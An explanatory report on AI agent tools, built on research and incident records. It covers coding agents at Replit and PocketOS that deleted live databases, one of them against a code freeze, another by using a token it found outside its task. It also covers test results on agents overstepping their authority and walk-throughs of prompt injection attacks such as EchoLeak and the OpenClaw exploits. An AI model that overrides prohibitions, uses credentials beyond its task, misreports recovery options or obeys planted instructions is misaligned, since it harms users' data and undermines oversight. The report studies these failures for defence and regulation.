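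Because people and models can agree by chance, Stein also reports Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.7 for purpose but only about 0.3, a level considered fair, for the kind of work and for generality.

Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python software. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures.

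### From observing to acting

The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads grew from 80,000 to 14 million. Action tools made up 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

Over the whole period, the tools that developers published differed from the ones people downloaded:

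| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (any of the above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Most published tools only observe or calculate, but a few very popular servers, such as Microsoft's Playwright for controlling web browsers, shifted downloads towards tools that can act. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose downloads were of tools that can act. The evidence is stronger for the shift towards action than for the shift towards general-purpose tools, because human checkers agreed with the model's labels far more reliably on whether a tool can act than on whether it is general-purpose. Because downloads are concentrated in a few servers, one wrong label on a popular server could also noticeably change the general-purpose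 share.

Download counts measure use imperfectly. They can include repeat downloads by an automated system that fetches the same server each time it starts a new machine, and they miss people who switch on a chatbot's built-in connector. Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so installing a browser server only to read web pages adds to the count for its clicking and typing tools too. This probably exaggerates the share of action tools.

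Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads, but a smaller share of actual tool calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API, and nearly half were for software engineering. Even that may overstate how much agents are used for coding, because coding jobs tend to involve many calls. Stein's download figures therefore reflect programmers' habits more than those of agent users in general.

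Stein's results don't include private tools. A bank that connects an agent to its own payment system has no reason to publish the connection, and Knight Capital's link to the stock exchanges would not have appeared in a public directory either. Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do, and the undercount may be largest for the tools that could cause the most harm.

### Later counts

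Stein's dataset was the largest of its kind when the study came out, but a newer one has more than seven times as many tools. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected about 110,000 servers from 17 marketplaces and found 1,328,233 tools in the servers' code. Stein relied on the servers' written descriptions instead.

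Tang and colleagues put only 15% of the tools they classified under software development and conclude that MCP's use has spread beyond that field. The lower figure doesn't show a decline from Stein's 67%, because Stein used one broad category for designing and maintaining IT systems. Tang and colleagues have separate categories for infrastructure, data, security, the web and artificial intelligence, and Stein would presumably have counted much of this as IT.

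Many of the million tools are near-duplicates. Tang and colleagues sorted them into 58,915 functions and found that 74% of the tools had at least 20 alternatives that did roughly the same job. Eighteen tools, for example, send an email through Gmail. An agent that already has one of them can do little more with the other seventeen. This duplication makes it harder to keep a function from agents by withdrawing a single tool, although about a quarter of the functions are provided by only one tool.

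Other counts vary because researchers disagree about what to include. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) lists 78,302 possible servers and 284,845 tool records as of June 2026. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) started with 148,919 GitHub projects related to MCP and kept the 33,319 that had at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes. Only 3,703 met all three criteria. The study also found that the number of new projects peaked in March 2026, just after Stein's data ends.

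### Tools that move money

Stein counted 47 servers that could carry out payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, about 34 times as many. The total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown roughly in line with other tools, though comparing servers with tools is only approximate.

Even growth at the average rate can matter, because each new server gives more agents a way to lose money. Many of the new servers let agents make cryptocurrency transfers that are hard to reverse. Stein also found more action tools for high-stakes financial occupations than expected from the pattern across other jobs.

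It is harder to know how much money agents actually move. Anthropic found a group of tool calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency with little human direction, but it could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

Stein's monitoring was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, which is considering how to regulate such agents. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has said that existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and that a human is unlikely to be able to check everything they do, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Knight's staff had trouble checking everything that a much simpler program did.

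### Five changes that may increase risk

Stein argues that five changes in agents' tools increase risk: from observing to acting, from restricted to unrestricted environments, from low-stakes to high-stakes tasks, from small-scale to widespread use, and from human-written to AI-written tools.

Earlier cases give the most support to the claim that an agent can do more harm once its tools let it act as well as observe. GPT-4, for example, needed an action tool to order a chemical. An agent that can only observe can still cause harm through the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that are harmless separately reveal something sensitive when combined.

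An unrestricted environment lets an agent do more kinds of harm, but it doesn't always increase the amount. Knight's software could only send orders to stock exchanges, yet an agent with a web browser and no passwords might do much less damage than it did. The bigger problem with general-purpose tools is that they make an agent harder to supervise. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has clear risks, whereas a browser can download either a file the user needs or malware, so someone has to judge each use.

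Stein's measure of stakes is rough. It comes from a US Department of Labor survey in which workers report what effect their decisions usually have on other people or on their employer's reputation and finances. Each tool gets the score of the occupation it supports. By this measure, most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as running computer systems.

However, the score describes a whole job, and a tool may do only a small part of it. Medical tools in the dataset can process images but not authorise prescriptions, so a doctor's score overstates the stakes of using them. A tool that runs commands on a company's database might get a middling score even though it could delete the database. The score also misses rare disasters because it is based on the usual effect of decisions.

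The five do not include whether an action can be undone, though Stein suggests that future studies should record it. Anthropic classified 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Claude made these judgements and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true figure for human involvement is probably lower. The measured figure was 67% for complex tasks and 87% for very simple ones. The riskiest groups of calls included attempts to steal credentials, many of them probably security tests, and moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories.

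MCP lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are a poor guide to what agents can damage. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) covers 98,291 tools that agents can reach over the internet. Developers had labelled only 3.1% as destructive and had put no safety labels on 26%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no safety labels on 58.8% of the tools in a smaller random sample. MCP treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, but *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that a label protects users only if it causes the application running the agent to ask for their approval.

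Widespread use increases the number of agents that could cause harm, without changing what any one agent can do. Stein adds that many agents run on the same few models, so a single faulty update could make them all fail together. There would then be fewer but larger disasters than if the agents failed independently.

Stein's evidence on where people use agents is limited. About half of the downloads of servers with action tools came from the United States, but the location data covers only 528 servers and comes from PyPI, whose users are mostly Western.

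### Tools written with AI

AI-written tools could increase risk because the supply of tools is no longer limited to what people can write themselves. Stein found that the share of new servers built with AI assistance rose from 6% to 62%, based on traces in each project's first month, such as a line crediting a coding agent as co-author or a settings file for one. Claude Code accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers. Code copied from a chatbot leaves no such trace, so part of the rise may come from programmers switching from chatbots to coding agents that do leave traces.

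In *Hunt Them All*, a separate study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser found activity by AI bots in 8.3% of about 19,000 servers. After also looking for features typical of AI-written code, such as emoji and excessive error handling, they estimated that AI had helped write at least 20% of the servers. Stein's figure for the whole period, 28%, is reasonably close.

AI-written tools may also be less secure. Oliveira and Fiser confirmed exploitable flaws in 68 projects, and 42.6% of those showed signs of AI-written code, compared with an estimated 20% of all projects. But the 20% is a deliberately cautious estimate, and one of the signs, unused imports, appeared in half of all projects, so the real difference may be much smaller. Some of the flaws let an attacker run commands on the server or read files that its developer never meant to expose.

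If agents begin to write their own tools as needed, they may have no reason to publish them. Stein acknowledges that counting public tools would then stop being useful.

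## Coding agents that destroyed data they were trusted with

Programmers, the heaviest users of agent tools, often give a coding agent access to a command line, which lets it edit files, run programs and contact other computers. In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents working on ordinary tasks deleted the live databases of two small companies, though nobody had attacked the agents or told them to do harm.

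### Replit's agent and a live database

Replit is an online service where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days using it to build a web app. The agent's task was to make the user interface for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in the University of Alicante blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin then declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. During the freeze, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

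Replit gave the app one database for both development and live use, so the agent could erase live records through its everyday connection, without looking for another credential. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two databases. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters against making changes, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the warnings worked only if the model followed them.

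When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results, Fortune (2025) reported. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes such explanations afterwards and they may not match what produced the action. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version of the data. SaaStr calls this deception but also says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so the agent may have been wrong rather than deceptive. Replit's published documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, according to The Stack, and Lemkin got the data back.

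Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". In a post that NDTV reproduced, he announced separate databases for development and live use, and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit's current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. If it changes the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a column, publishing the app makes the same change to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them.

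### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, it was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

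The agent searched for a token that would let it send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It sent a single command to delete the volume that held the live database, and Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation. Within nine seconds the database was gone, and PocketOS could no longer see its recent backups. Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them.

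PocketOS and Railway describe the token differently. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and says that every Railway token has unlimited permissions. In Railway's write-up of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that someone had "granted" the agent the token, but Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the agent found it on a PocketOS computer.

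Abdelwahab is therefore right that PocketOS could have used a narrower token, but doing so might not have helped. Railway's narrower tokens are mainly restricted to certain projects or environments, whereas Crane needed a token restricted to certain actions. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, a token limited to that service could presumably still have deleted its database.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the missing data by Sunday. Cooper said the recovery took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Crane, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but reported no reply from either.

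The recovery relied on disaster backups that Railway keeps at another site, but customers could not count on getting them. After someone else lost a volume through the same kind of command on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the help forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and a customer with less publicity might have received the same answer.

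### How a program inherits permissions

When someone starts a program, the operating system normally lets it do whatever that person's account can do. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls the permissions an agent gets from its environment "ambient authority". A coding agent on a developer's computer can usually read the developer's files, including any that contain tokens. Once it sends a token to another service, it has the token's permissions there too.

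The PocketOS agent's access to a developer's files gave it the token, and the token gave it access to the whole Railway account. The computer checked whether the user account could read the file, and Railway checked whether the token was valid, but neither checked whether the task called for deleting anything.

Goel built a small agent on GPT-5.1 and ran it ten times in each of several scenarios. In one scenario, it accessed secrets stored in its environment in all ten runs. In another, it used an unrestricted command line in four of the ten runs, although simpler file tools would have been enough. Goel designed the scenarios to reveal these problems, so the figures are weak evidence of how often they happen.

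The standard remedy is least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It limits the damage from mistakes as well as attacks, so it suits an agent that nobody suspects of bad intentions.

At PocketOS, a narrower credential, delayed deletion or separate backups would each have changed the loss in a different way:

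| Safeguard | Effect of the agent's command | Data lost |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Volume deleted at once | Three months of records, until Railway found its own copy |
| A token that can only manage web addresses | Command refused | None |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Deletion scheduled, and a person can cancel it | None, if someone notices in time |
| Nightly backups that the token cannot reach | Volume deleted at once | Up to a day of records |

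Only the narrower token would have stopped the command. The delay would probably have worked just as well, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the company has since extended the delay to commands that programs send. Even with backups, the rental firms would have had no working system while PocketOS restored the data.

Railway's delay protects whole volumes but not the records inside a database. In another thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a database command asked for the same recovery as PocketOS and was told that these were "two very different scenarios". Replit's agent also erased records inside a database, so a delay like Railway's would not have saved them.

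Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. An agent with a command line can still find an old token on the same computer and use it to bypass the server, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The owner also has to remove or restrict the old tokens.

### Later incidents

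For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. They compared each report with the most detailed source they could find, corrected 76 and found that two contradicted their sources. One of the two was a widely read story that an agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

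In a September 2026 case that involved access rather than deletion, the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent entered government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. Wang and colleagues cite only a Guardian article, so the details are uncertain. In their reconstruction, the browser had a saved sign-in that opened a restricted area, and agents built on five models used it in 14 of 15 runs. The real agent may have got in some other way, but the test shows that agents readily use permissions they happen to have.

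Of the incidents that Wang and colleagues considered suitable for testing, 72 caused harm outside demonstrations and evaluations, and 62 of these involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. By contrast, 88 of the 89 incidents that researchers staged on commercial products involved an attacker. Security companies' lists of such demonstrations are therefore a poor guide to what usually goes wrong.

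Incident reports can't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without harm and people mostly write about dramatic failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits involving files. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, some of the loss was permanent. That figure is probably too high for accidents in general, since people have less reason to report a file they restored in a minute.

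### How often agents make these mistakes in tests

Experiments can also count the runs that cause no harm. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced an early example, ToolEmu, in 2023. A language model simulated the tools' replies, so the researchers could see how an agent might mishandle a bank account, for example, without connecting it to a bank. This makes it easy to test many tools, but a simulated reply may differ from what real software would do. Wang and colleagues used a real command line for their deletion tests because a simulated one would hide how commands interpret file locations.

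Researchers rebuilt reported incidents offline and made a second version of each that lacked only the suspected cause. In the Replit reconstruction, the agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze, and the program's tests reset a table in the live database. In the second version, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs of the first version and in none of the 15 runs of the second. This supports the view that running tests on the live database was dangerous, although the reports do not establish that a test caused the real deletion.

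In 48 reconstructions without an attacker, the five models caused the reported harm in 20% to 31% of runs. They did so in at most 1% of runs when the suspected cause was missing. None of the five was among the strongest models of late 2026. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs on a subset that also included attacks, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

These error rates come from situations that had already gone wrong once, so the rate in everyday work must be far lower. Nobody has measured how common such situations are, but if one task in 1,000 involved one and an agent caused harm in a quarter of them, one task in 4,000 would end in harm.

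Commercial products also did better than the averages. Wang and colleagues ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI on ten incidents with no one approving their actions. Both avoided harm in every run of nine incidents, including Replit's, but failed every run of the tenth, in which a user's files are stored in iCloud and the computer holds only empty placeholders. The agent copies the placeholders to a new folder and deletes the original placeholders, which destroys the files.

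Agents often did not recognise the danger. In 164 harmful runs by two of the models, the agent never named the hazard before acting, although an earlier tool output had shown it in 64 of them. In the reconstructions that the models failed most often, agents still caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs when the user's rule was repeated. A note stating the hazard and its consequence, for example that running the tests would erase the live database, cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures to 1 run in 40, but some other models still failed up to 62% of the time. Lemkin's eleven warnings were rules of the kind that helped little, and they could not have mentioned the shared database because he did not know about it.

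*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the broader problem of agents doing more than the user authorised on harmless tasks. In one of its 500 scenarios, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of the live system's passwords. Three of four products deleted that file.

Across all scenarios, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, so the software around a model can matter more than the model. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because people who checked 50 runs found that about a quarter of the flagged ones were false alarms. *Overeager Coding Agents* also counts minor overreach. So does *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*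 (2026), which found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks.

### Whether people make the same mistakes

People also delete live databases. In 2024 Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. Copies in another Google region did not help, but the fund recovered because it also kept a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). Railway's software would also have carried out the PocketOS command if an employee had sent it by mistake.

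This is a good argument against blaming the model alone, and it supports the older safeguards, which work whether a person or an agent makes the mistake. But it doesn't show that agents are as safe as people. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Qu and colleagues gave their tasks to human programmers, so their results don't show whether agents or people make more mistakes.

Agents may make different mistakes from people. Abdelwahab argues that a person who types a command knows why, and understands that the live system matters more than the test version. Railway has an interest in stressing the agent's part, but the argument fits this case. An employee with a faulty test credential would probably have asked a colleague before searching unrelated files for another one. The agent also needed only one command, so a limit on actions per second would not have helped PocketOS, although it would have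 prevented most of Knight Capital's loss.

Agents' mistakes may also be more alike than people's. In 18 of Wang and colleagues' 108 reconstructions, all five models caused harm at least once, and in 51 none did. Differences between the situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained only 2%. A second model asked to check the first may therefore miss the same hazard.

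### The cost of asking for approval

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself before they delete anything important. In Wang and colleagues' tests, none of the five models caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm actions. But GPT-5.6-luna, one of OpenAI's models, finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%) under this arrangement, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) with no defence. Qu and colleagues found no such reduction in completed tasks. OpenHands completed about 75% of its tasks, and the other products completed 70% to 74%. But they left out OpenHands runs that ran out of time, which may hide some of the delay.

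The simulated user approved only what the task called for and never got tired. Goel warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and a careful check takes 30 seconds. Checking every call would take 100 minutes, and most people would soon start approving calls without reading them. In Anthropic's sample of agents' tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person who checked only irreversible calls would check one or two a day.

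It is hard to tell which calls those are. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion from the command line as an ordinary web request, which can look similar to a request to change a web address. Cursor would have had to interpret Railway's commands to detect the danger, but Railway's own software already identified the command as a volume deletion. Railway could have held the command until a person approved it, without interrupting the agent's other work.

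## Assistants that can be hijacked through what they read

An outsider can hijack an agent by putting instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read, which security researchers call prompt injection. The attacker can then use the agent's tools, so the possible harm depends on what those tools can do. Prompt injection can cause the same kind of damage as the coding agents that deleted the Replit and PocketOS databases, though nobody attacked those agents.

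### Why models follow instructions in what they read

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that people often confuse prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim, with jailbreaking, in which the user tricks a model into saying something it shouldn't.

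The software around a model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls into one sequence of text. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message asks the assistant to forward all password-reset emails to an outside address. The model is trained to follow instructions in ordinary language, and it cannot reliably tell which of the two requests came from the employee.

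Website developers can largely prevent SQL injection because database commands have a fixed format that software can check, but ordinary language has no such format. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a guide to the risks of AI agents, recommends using special markers to separate a system's instructions from other text. This helps, but only training makes a model follow the markers, and an attacker may be able to imitate them.

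### EchoLeak and the lethal trifecta

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak a company's data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions, putting confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's software tried to load the image, it sent those details to the attacker.

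The employee did not have to click anything. Copilot could not send email on its own, so a list of its tools would have shown no obvious way for data to leave. Microsoft had filters for injected instructions and outside links, and it restricted where images could come from, but the attack got past all these defences.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public learned of it, and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's deep research feature that worked when a user had connected the feature to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have found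 no trace of the theft in its records.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to extract data from a deployed AI product. That seems overstated, because EchoLeak was only a demonstration by Aim, and Willison lists similar demonstrations against ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and other products from April 2023 onward.

Willison argues that these attacks need three things, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Each is an ordinary feature, and the danger comes from combining them. Spera proves that tools that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A single tool can also supply all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code, read comments that anyone can post, and publish changes.

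Companies usually respond to a demonstrated attack by closing the route the data left through. They can't do this when users combine tools from different suppliers, which MCP makes easy.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, relies on a language model such as Claude or DeepSeek, and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram. It spread quickly in early 2026, and 247,000 people had starred it on GitHub by March. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* says users gave it constant access to their files, email, calendar and command line. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot could only leak information, but an agent with these tools can also delete files and run programs.

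MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack methods, investigated four security failures that researchers reported within ten days (MITRE, 2026). Two did not depend on prompt injection. On 25 January, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the public internet, where a stranger could collect credentials for connected services and give the agent commands. On 1 February, another researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could let an attacker take over the agent, turn off its requests for confirmation and run commands on the owner's computer.

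The other two involved malicious text. On 26 January researchers hid instructions in a "skill", a downloadable package describing how OpenClaw should do a task. The skill's download count passed 4,000 within an hour. On 3 February the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could imitate the markers OpenClaw used to control its model. The agent then ran a script that added the attacker's instructions to its future prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it commands.

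Snyk's *Your Clawdbot (OpenClaw) AI Assistant Has Shell Access* describes a demonstration of an even simpler attack, which needed only an email. A researcher wrote to his own assistant from an unfamiliar address, claimed to be himself, and got it to reveal a file of stored credentials.

OpenClaw saves notes for later use, so planted instructions can remain after the original message is gone. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, the user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no record of which to trust. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) ran separate tests for planting false information and for its later effects. In one test, the agent's notes listed an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location, and the researchers checked whether the agent would later send credentials there.

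These cases were demonstrations, so they don't show how many users lost anything. MITRE's catalogue lists theft through an agent's tools as something attackers have already done, but it lists destruction of data only as something researchers have demonstrated.

### How developers and authorities responded

OpenClaw's developers warn in their security guidance that anyone allowed to message a shared agent may be able to steal data through its tools, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools*. One maintainer said that people who cannot use a command line should not use OpenClaw.

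ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits later audited the software and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity. In some cases, a permission was lost when one request led to several steps, or the agent kept access its owner had withdrawn. The developers fixed the problems that needed action. These fixes limit what a hijacked agent can reach, but they do not stop the model from following planted instructions. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, still did not run untrusted code in a sandbox by default.

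In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the risk of leaks and unauthorised deletion. Meanwhile, several Chinese local governments announced plans to build an industry around it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a rule for designers. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

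- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changing things as well as sending data out.

The difference matters for a firm's office assistant. Suppose the firm can connect the assistant to email from strangers, to its 10,000 customer records (with permission to edit them), and to a tool for sending email. Assume that the incoming email contains nothing private and that data can leave only through the sending tool. A stranger who emails the firm could then cause these harms:

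| Tools connected | Steal records | Delete records | Send scams in the firm's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only one | No | No | No |
| Incoming email and records | No | Yes | No |
| Incoming email and sending | No | No | Yes |
| Records and sending | No | No | No |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Removing the sending tool prevents theft and scams, but a stranger can still get the assistant to delete the records. Removing access to the records prevents theft and deletion but not scams. Stopping the assistant from reading strangers' email prevents all three, although the assistant could still leak or delete records by mistake.

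An assistant that reads incoming email and can edit a firm's records, but cannot send data out, lacks Willison's third ingredient. A stranger can still use it to destroy data by emailing it instructions. Meta's rule covers this case because permission to edit the records counts as property C. If the firm makes the records read-only, the assistant complies with the rule and the stranger can no longer use it to delete them.

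Each remedy makes the assistant less useful. An assistant that reads email only from known senders can't help new customers. One without access to the records can't tell a customer when an order will arrive. If the assistant needs approval to send email, an employee has to read every reply. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses, such as unsupervised background tasks, are hard to fit within the rule.

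### How often hijacking works

In January 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The tests used AgentDojo, a test environment developed at ETH Zurich that simulates workplaces, travel services, Slack channels and bank accounts. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task but comes across text meant to make it do something harmful.

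The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model and tested them on tasks they had not used during the design. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three settings they were not designed for. The 11% figure therefore greatly understated the risk from an attacker who adapts to the model.

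CAISI also tested five malicious tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but running a malicious program worked often and stealing many files worked rarely. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times and counted any success, the average rose to 80%. Some attacks must have failed nearly every time, because 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost certainly include at least one success.

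A later competition drew more than 400 people, who made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Some models resisted far better than others, but more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, while the reverse was less common.

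Newer models do much better on some tests. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat (for Opus 4.6), and a later Decoder article (for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). Gray Swan is a security company that tests models.

| Model | Test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) |
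| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% (200 attempts) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | — | 5.5% (15 attempts) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | — | 2.0% (15 attempts) |

The results for Opus 4.6 show how much an agent's tools and surroundings matter. The same attack always failed in a restricted coding environment, but it eventually succeeded in 78.6% of cases when the agent controlled a graphical interface. Extra safeguards lowered that rate only to 57.1%.

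Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most resistant model yet on an outside prompt-injection test. These are large improvements, but even a low success rate for attacks can produce many victims, because an attacker can email huge numbers of people at almost no cost. If 2% of 100,000 assistants were vulnerable to the same message, the attacker would hijack 2,000 of them.

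Results outside the laboratory vary just as widely. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting the public to extract a secret from an OpenClaw assistant by email. The assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6, received more than 6,000 emails and never revealed the secret. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than many real situations. The assistant had instructions not to reply, so attackers learned little from their failures, and after about 500 emails it noted that it was probably in a security exercise.

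Other agents have done much worse. In September 2026 a researcher asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, and it ran an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic replied that the product was working as designed. Goel's GPT-5.1 agent followed instructions planted in a code project in nine of ten runs.

Changing the model can also change the risk, even when the tools stay the same. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that more kinds of attack had higher success rates when OpenClaw ran on Kimi-K2.5 than on GPT-5.4 mini. OpenClaw handled outside material poorly with either model.

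### What the rules miss

The trifecta describes how attackers steal data, and avoiding it does much less to prevent other harms. Google gives the example of a calendar invitation that hides an instruction to open the user's front door when the user later says an unrelated word. This attack doesn't require the agent to send any data out.

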